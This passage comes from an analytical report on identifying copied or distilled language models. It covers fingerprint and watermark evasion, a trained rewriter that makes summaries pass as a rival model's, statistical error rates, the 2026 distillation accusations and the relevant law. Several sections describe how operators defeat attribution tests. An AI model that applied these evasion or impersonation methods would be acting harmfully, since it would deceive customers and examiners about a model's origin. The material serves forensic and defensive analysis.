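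Eight of the ten schemes plant something in the model, so they are watermarks in the sense used here. The experiments therefore don't show how well natural fingerprints, such as Stemma's shared mistakes or traces of the training order, would withstand an informed opponent. Like RoFL, LLMPrint uses prompts that end in gibberish, so it may be vulnerable to the same filtering.

Evasion makes positive results less informative as well as negative ones. Suppose a test flags 90% of copied models and 1% of unrelated ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90. If operators who try to evade it succeed 94% of the time, it will flag only 5.4% of their copies:

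0.90 × 0.06 = 0.054

A flag is then about five times as likely for a disguised copy as for an unrelated model. The lack of a flag is almost no evidence that a model is not a copy, because 94.6% of disguised copies and 99% of unrelated models would not be flagged.

### Attribution by the structure of an argument

A paraphrase changes the wording of an argument more than its organisation. One model might state a conclusion and give three separate reasons for it, while another might use each reason to support the next. In *Show Me How You Reason and I'll Tell You Who You Are*, Kikteva, Romazanov and colleagues (2026) try to identify models by such differences.

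The method first uses argument mining to identify the claims in a text and how they relate to one another. This produces a reasoning graph, with claims as points and their relations as lines. A graph neural network then learns which structures are typical of each model.

Kikteva and colleagues compared this with Longformer, a neural network that reads the text itself. When they paraphrased texts or translated them into another language and back, their method led by up to 27 percentage points. On texts from model versions not included in training, it led by 19 points. Structure therefore seems to survive rewording and model updates better than the features Longformer uses.

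A lead of 27 points could mean 87% against 60%, or 47% against 20%, and only the first would be much use to an examiner. It is also the largest lead reported, not the average. The method needs text that contains an argument, so it is unlikely to help with a recipe or a short factual answer.

An operator who knows the method could use software to reorder or merge the reasons. This is probably harder to do without damaging the text than replacing words. Paraphrasing and back-translation don't target the structure, so the method's success against them doesn't show that it would withstand an attack that does.

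### Making one model look like another

Hiding a model's origin and imitating a particular rival are different aims. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) treats imitation as an attack in which the imitated author is the victim. With models, the victim may be a customer who pays for Claude and gets a cheaper model, or a developer that is accused because someone else's text resembles its model's output.

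In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often deliberate imitation succeeds. They had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides. Four kinds of classifier identified which model wrote the unaltered summaries with an average accuracy of 85.9%.

The researchers then trained a small model, with 4 billion weights, to rewrite a summary in the style of a chosen rival. The model never had access to the classifiers that would judge its rewrites. Those classifiers attributed 60.8% of the rewritten summaries to the chosen rival (70.2% for news) and only 14.3% to the true source.

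Earlier rewriting methods were much better at hiding the source than at imitating a target. With the least successful method, 61.3% of summaries were attributed to a model other than their true source, but only 20.4% to the intended model. An even spread across the three other models would give the same share (61.3 ÷ 3 = 20.4). The best earlier method got 33.1% of summaries attributed to the intended model.

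GPT-4o was poor at impersonating people partly because it was prompted rather than trained to do it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* found that more elaborate prompts, including ones that made the model plan its imitation, hardly improved the results. Yuan and colleagues' rewriter did much better because they trained it on rewrites that had fooled a classifier of their own. A failed prompt therefore doesn't show that a trained imitator would fail too.

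The rewriter's success depended heavily on which model it imitated and the kind of text. Classifiers attributed 64% to 70% of the imitations of the other three models to their targets, but only 39.7% of the imitations of Claude to Claude. For Claude, the figure ranged from 5% on scientific papers to 70% on news. The rewritten summaries were about as faithful to the source documents as those from the better prompting methods, so the rewriter didn't succeed merely by changing the content.

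Adding Google's open model Gemma to the classifiers' list of candidates cut the rewriter's success rate on the same news summaries from 70.2% to 41.4%. After the researchers trained the rewriter further to turn Gemma's summaries into imitations of the commercial models, it succeeded 68.3% of the time. This is close to what a dishonest reseller would want, since Gemma is cheap to run.

More text would usually make the mistake worse. If an examiner classifies 100 rewritten summaries from one service, about 61 will point to the imitated model and 14 to the real one. The examiner may take that consistency as confirmation. But the experiment covered only short summaries, and longer or more varied text might preserve habits that the rewriter didn't learn to change.

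Detection can also go wrong when nobody is trying to evade it. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a method that identified AI-written text from a model's internal representations became less accurate when software had paraphrased the human texts too. People who use a paraphrasing tool could therefore come under suspicion for text they wrote themselves.

An accuser can also manufacture a match. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) points out that unrelated models may answer natural questions identically. In the Stemma experiments, an unrelated Qwen model did so on 21 of 40 random questions. An accuser who saw the answers first could publish only those 21 questions and report perfect agreement.

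Which tests resist false incrimination depends on who is trying to mislead the examiner:

- **An outsider who writes like A.** Style classifiers are vulnerable. A watermark resists if the key is secret and the outsider can't learn to imitate the mark. The signature in A's final layers also resists, because forging it is impractical by known methods.
- **Somebody who wants B to look guilty.** Text posted online under B's name proves little. An examiner who collects replies directly from B's service avoids this trap, although B's operator can still alter them.
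- **An owner who falsely claims B.** An owner can use its own secrets to fabricate evidence, so tests that rely on them resist only if an independent examiner collects B's outputs and the owner committed to its secrets beforehand.

Comparing the two models' weights directly offers the best protection in all three cases, provided that an independent party obtains both sets. It is very hard to produce a set of weights that closely matches another without a copy of the other.

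A scheme can resist false claims of ownership and still be easy to evade. Chain & Hash uses a cryptographic calculation to determine the secret replies, so an owner can't simply choose replies that a competitor's model already gives. But when Nasery and colleagues tested it along with nine other schemes, their attack defeated at least 95% of its queries.

### Secret prompts, several signals and tests fixed in advance

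Keeping the queries secret stops an operator from preparing a special answer to each one, but it isn't enough by itself, since all ten schemes had secret queries. Nasery and colleagues also recommend queries that look like those of ordinary users, replies that aren't unusually confident, and checks that don't require an exact match. They advise making the secrets independent, so that an operator who discovers one learns nothing about the rest.

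*One Token Is Enough* uses harmless questions to avoid suspicion and measures how often each answer comes back. The examiner can reword the questions, so a list of known test prompts wouldn't catch them all. But an operator might notice the many similar questions the method needs, and changing the sampling settings could shift the answer frequencies.

Secret prompts can also stop working after an owner sends them, because they are then in the operator's logs and the operator can train a later version of the model to answer them differently. An owner might therefore divide its prompts into batches and use each batch only once.

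Combining several signals helps only if the same alteration doesn't spoil them all. Yuan and colleagues tested their rewriter against four classifiers with different designs, and it evaded each one better than earlier methods did. Results from four classifiers on the same rewritten text are therefore much weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Combining evidence from the text, the training order and the access logs is more useful, because rewriting the replies can't change the logs.

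The rule for combining tests also matters. Suppose three independent tests each catch 80% of copied models and wrongly flag 1% of unrelated ones.

| Rule | Copied models caught | Unrelated models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one test is enough | 99.2% | 3.0% |
| All three tests must agree | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

Requiring all the tests to agree protects innocent developers, but it lets an operator escape detection by defeating just one. Accepting a flag from any one test makes evasion harder but triples the false alarms. An owner could use the looser rule to decide which models to investigate and the stricter one before making an accusation.

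Committing to a test before the suspect model is released addresses false claims more than evasion. The owner can record the prompts, its own model's answers, the scoring rule and the threshold in a file, then publish a cryptographic hash of it. The hash doesn't reveal the file's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. In a dispute, an independent examiner can check the file against the hash and run the test. Because the owner chose the prompts before the suspect was released, it can't have picked them to match the suspect's answers.

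As with watermark keys, an owner could register many tests and reveal only the best result, so it should disclose every test to the examiner. The owner can't completely fix the list of comparison models in advance, because a fair comparison may need models released at about the same time as the suspect model. It can instead fix the rule for choosing them, such as including every open-weight model of similar size released in the previous year.

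## How much has output evidence counted in real accusations, and how much should it?

Output evidence has played almost no visible part in the main distillation accusations of 2025 and 2026. The accusers have mostly published counts of accounts and requests, and descriptions of traffic patterns. Such evidence can show that a company collected a model's replies, but not that the replies influenced a model it released. Output tests could help to show this second step, but even a good test is weak evidence against a company nobody had other reasons to suspect.

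### Accounts, requests and metadata

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work. Just Security quotes a passage about code that DeepSeek employees had written to obtain American models' outputs. Mahmood, testifying to the same committee, quoted another about "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines". Both passages make claims about DeepSeek's conduct and don't compare R1's writing with that of an OpenAI model.

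Anthropic's accusation later that month was more detailed. It counted 16 million exchanges through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with about 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests, and that it used metadata to trace them to particular researchers at the company. It said the metadata for Moonshot matched the public profiles of senior staff. The evidence against MiniMax included timing, because the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

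In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign that ran from 22 April to 5 June, as Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, recounts. It involved 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. Anthropic published much higher figures in September, when it accused seven companies:

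| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax, SenseTime | No figure | | |

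Alibaba's daily average was 640,000 in the June accusation. Either the campaign grew quickly or Anthropic later found accounts that it had missed.

The US government also made accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained in April of Chinese distillation campaigns in general. On 22 July he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. According to CyberScoop, he described an internal platform that let Moonshot switch between ways of reaching American models, but didn't explain how the government knew. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) adds that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs had gone into K3.

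In early September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It lists the American models each company targeted and the routes its requests took. For Moonshot it lists 18 models, including Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role and said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Neither article mentions a comparison of the Chinese and American models' outputs.

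On 30 September OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", meaning the systematic, unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train another. That wording is weak because activity can be consistent with several explanations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on Moonshot's behalf, but gave no technical evidence for this and declined to share more for security reasons.

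### From collected replies to a released model

To prove distillation, an accuser has to show that the requests came from the accused company, that the company trained a model on the replies, and that this training changed a model it released.

Request records are best at showing that many accounts acted together. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks ordinary on its own. When variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, a coincidence is very unlikely. OpenAI's case depends more on the content of the requests, because the 16,000 suspicious prompts it saw over 24 and 25 July came from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. OpenAI hasn't published the pattern its accusation relies on. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so a few of the prompts could have come from people studying it.

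Linking the accounts to a company is harder, because companies use the same resellers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts it associated with Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In an earlier case, a reseller mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The total attributed to a company may therefore include other customers' traffic. Metadata that identifies individual employees is much better evidence, but outsiders have had to rely on Anthropic's account of it. A company might also query a rival's model only to compare it with its own, but it is unlikely to need 151 million exchanges for that.

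Training normally takes place on the accused company's computers, where the teacher model's owner can't see it. But the companies accused here may have given Anthropic a partial view by using Claude for their own engineering. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used Claude to help build its infrastructure for developing models. Records of that work could show a company feeding Claude's replies into a training run, which would be far stronger evidence than a count of requests.

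Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It doesn't explain how it knows this and reports no test of the Qwen models' outputs. It is more cautious about Zhipu, saying the company "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a model learned from them. Since 1,000 examples can be enough, the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February could have been plenty, while another developer might collect millions of replies and discard most of them. Lists of targeted models are a poor guide too. According to CyberScoop's summary of the advisory, DeepSeek used twelve American models to make training data for R1 and one other model. One of the twelve, Grok 4, came out in July 2025, about six months after R1, so it can't have influenced the version of R1 that made DeepSeek famous.

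The accusers also have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which it already supported. This is a reason to want an independent check of their records, though it doesn't make the records false.

### Two weeks between Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The claim about Kimi K3 drew the most specific reply. Moonshot's Randy Xian pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 followed on 15 July, and joked, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

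Given the dates, Fable 5 almost certainly didn't play a large role in K3's pre-training, since K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and nobody trains a model of that size in two weeks. The dates don't rule out a final round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's replies, which could involve a small amount of data. That might improve K3 at particular tasks, but it wouldn't explain most of what the model can do. Chow reports that AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time to train K3 on Fable 5's replies.

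Anthropic's September report gives little support to the claim that Moonshot trained on Fable 5. In it, Anthropic describes the campaigns it had detected since February as aimed at its Opus models, and says most of the customer requests that Moonshot allegedly relayed to Claude in one ten-day period went to Opus. The only distillation case in the report that involved Fable or the related Mythos models was Zhipu's, and Zhipu gave up its attempt on Fable. The US agencies may have evidence from cloud companies or intelligence sources that Anthropic lacks, but Anthropic's published figures fit training on Opus much better than training on Fable 5.

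Several outside experts called the White House's accusation "political" or "reckless" and complained that it came without evidence, according to Shen. They also argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's output, which affects whether distillation is unlawful but not whether it happened. On 9 September, China's commerce ministry said the American allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

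American companies were divided too. Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes a letter of 24 July in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary methods of developing models with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed the letter.

None of these replies contains evidence about what K3 was trained on. Moonshot could provide some by letting an independent examiner see dated checkpoints and training data from June and July.

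### What output tests could add

An output test checks for the effect of training, so it can work however the developer obtained the teacher's replies. This matters most when the developer bought the replies. Anthropic says SenseTime's training data included users' conversations with Claude, which data vendors had acquired from apps and routing services that secretly logged them. Anthropic's own records of those conversations would contain ordinary questions from many people, with nothing to connect them to SenseTime.

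The allegation about MiniMax is similar but more circumstantial. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to run a service that resells access to Claude and OpenAI's models. The service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, and Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to harvest conversations for training. But a reseller might choose the same range because customers in China can't easily buy those models elsewhere. The harvesting explanation would become more likely if MiniMax's next model were much closer to Claude in style and much better at predicting Claude's reasoning than its current one.

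A positive test still couldn't show how the developer got Claude's replies, or whether a buyer knew where they came from. The accuser would need invoices, contracts or account records for that.

Kimi K3 would be a good subject for a test because its weights are public and Anthropic could supply Claude's full reasoning. The hard part would be separating Fable 5's influence from that of other Claude models. The detectors that attributed nearly every K3 text to Claude can't do this, since training on Opus could have the same effect. A checkpoint of K3 from 30 June would be more useful. If it already resembled Claude as closely as the released version does, Fable 5 could hardly be the cause, unless Moonshot had access to Fable 5 before its public release.

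Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria to guide reinforcement learning. Output tests would probably add little to this allegation, because training on grades doesn't expose the student model to Claude's prose.

### How often is a flagged suspect guilty?

Suppose that 5% of the developers an owner suspects really did train on its model's replies. The owner has a test with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the guilty, and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 suspects, 50 are guilty and 950 are innocent, so on average the test flags:

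Guilty: 50 × 0.90 = 45

Innocent: 950 × 0.05 = 47.5

The share of flagged suspects who are guilty is 45 ÷ (45 + 47.5), or about 49%. A flag raises the probability of guilt almost tenfold, but even with a test that sounds accurate, a flagged suspect is about as likely to be innocent as guilty. The test is better at clearing people, since only five of the roughly 907 suspects it doesn't flag are guilty, or 0.6%, provided that none of the guilty have tried to evade it.

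The next table shows how the answer changes with the share of guilty suspects and the false positive rate, keeping sensitivity at 90%.

| Guilty before the test | Guilty if flagged, 5% false positives | Guilty if flagged, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 49% | 83% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% |

This is why output tests work well alongside request logs. If the logs show a company collecting replies in bulk, the chance that it trained on them may be 50% or more before any test, and a positive result then raises it to about 95%.

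The starting probability also depends on exactly what the accuser claims. Kimi K3 could plausibly have learned something from Claude, if only from text on the web. K3 was much less likely to have learned from Fable 5 in the first two weeks of July. A test that can't distinguish the two claims will mostly support the one that was more probable to begin with.

Real tests may also have worse error rates than this example. With an unfamiliar teacher, the reference-based test had a likelihood ratio of only 2.6. At that ratio, if 5% of suspects were guilty, about 12% of those flagged would be guilty.

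False alarms affect customers as well as rival developers. The September advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that every mistake would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to find out. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would flag 90 distillers and 999 ordinary customers among 100,000 accounts.

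### Testing many candidates

The advisory says that Moonshot distilled 18 American models. Suppose an examiner compares an innocent suspect with 18 possible teachers, using a separate test with a 5% false positive rate for each. If the results are independent, the probability of at least one false match is:

1 − 0.95¹⁸ = 0.60

Several of the 18 models are closely related, so the results wouldn't be fully independent. That lowers the figure, but it would probably stay well above 5%. To correct for 18 comparisons, the examiner could require a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.003, from each test, though the tests would then miss more genuine students.

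The same problem arises if an examiner tries several sets of prompts, measures of style or reference models and reports only the combination that worked.

Searching many candidates also turns up innocent ones that closely match the evidence. In 2004 the FBI searched a database of tens of millions of people for a fingerprint found on a bag of detonators after the Madrid train bombings. Its examiners matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and the FBI arrested him. Spanish police then matched it to another man. The database was so large that the FBI was likely to find a close match to the print by chance. The examiners who checked the match already knew their colleague's conclusion, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

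### Forensic standards

American courts have a set of questions for evidence of this kind from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider whether a scientific method is reliable before letting an expert testify about it. The questions are a guide, and a method doesn't have to satisfy all of them.

| *Daubert* question | Output tests | Attribution from request records |
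|---|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, where researchers have published it and the models are open | Only if the provider shares its logs |
| Have other specialists reviewed it? | Many papers describe such tests, though most are recent | Companies and agencies have published conclusions but little underlying data |
| What is its error rate? | Researchers have measured it, mostly on small or favourable samples | The accusers have published none |
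| Do standards control its use? | Examiners have no agreed prompts, comparison models or thresholds | Investigators have standards for preserving digital records, but not for recognising distillation |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Not as proof: several methods' own developers advise against relying on them alone | They accept logs as evidence, though not every conclusion drawn from them |

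The right-hand column describes what the public has seen. In a lawsuit, the accused company could demand the logs and have its own expert examine them, so the request evidence may be much stronger than it looks from outside.

Known error rates are the hardest requirement for output tests to meet. If a test makes no mistakes on n innocent models, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 innocent models. These models would also have to resemble the suspect and never have learned from the alleged teacher. Developers of modern assistants can rarely promise that their models haven't learned from the teacher, because so much text on the web comes from chatbots. Researchers can train small innocent models, as Chen and Du did, but can't be sure that the error rate would be the same for models hundreds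 of times larger.

Blind testing is much easier to arrange. A third party could collect replies from the suspect, several known students of the alleged teacher, and unrelated models that write like the teacher. The examiner would see only code names and wouldn't know who had been accused or how many students to expect. If the examiner picked out the suspect and the known students but none of the unrelated models, the result would be far more convincing than one from an examiner who knew which answer the client wanted. The test would also give an error rate, though only from a small sample, on models chosen to be hard to tell apart.

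A second examiner should be able to repeat the whole analysis, which requires the prompts, dates, model versions, comparison models and every test the first examiner ran, including those that found nothing. Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish details that would help future distillers avoid detection, and OpenAI gave this reason for saying no more about Moonshot. But a court or an independent laboratory can examine confidential material without releasing it, and the accusers could have offered outside experts the same access before going public.

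### How the law treats copying

Most of the legal claims available to a teacher's owner don't depend on proving that the student writes like the teacher.

Contract law is the most direct route. The leading American developers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. A customer who opens accounts under false names and collects millions of replies has broken the terms whether or not any model improved as a result. Evidence that the replies shaped a successful product would matter more for setting compensation. But contract law generally binds only those who agreed to the terms. A company that bought transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to them, and the model's owner may struggle to enforce an American judgment in China.

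Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits obtaining such information through theft, misrepresentation or other improper means, but it allows people to work it out by studying a product. A reply that a provider sends to any paying customer is hard to call a secret. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because the provider withholds it. The accounts' false identities could count as misrepresentation in either case, but only if what the accounts obtained was secret.

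Copyright is less useful. US courts require a human author, so text that a model writes by itself has no copyright there. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image, but awarded it to the person who had prompted the model. Developers' terms also usually give customers whatever rights exist in the outputs. Even where copyright applies, it covers particular wording, not a general style or ability.

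These gaps may help explain why the American companies have appealed to Congress and the White House instead of suing. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough for a company to sue over it. The difficulty of collecting damages abroad may matter just as much, since a company could sue for breach of contract without a legal definition of distillation.

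Weight theft fits existing law much better than distillation does. Closed weights are strong candidates for trade secret protection because they are valuable and their owners guard them. Breaking into a computer to copy them is also a crime in most countries. A company that receives stolen weights can be liable too, if it knew or should have known they were stolen. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled, because an automated process sets the numbers. Output evidence would matter more in a theft case than in a distillation case. A match with the signature in a model's final layers could persuade a judge to order the suspect to hand over its weights, and comparing them could settle whether the suspect had a copy.
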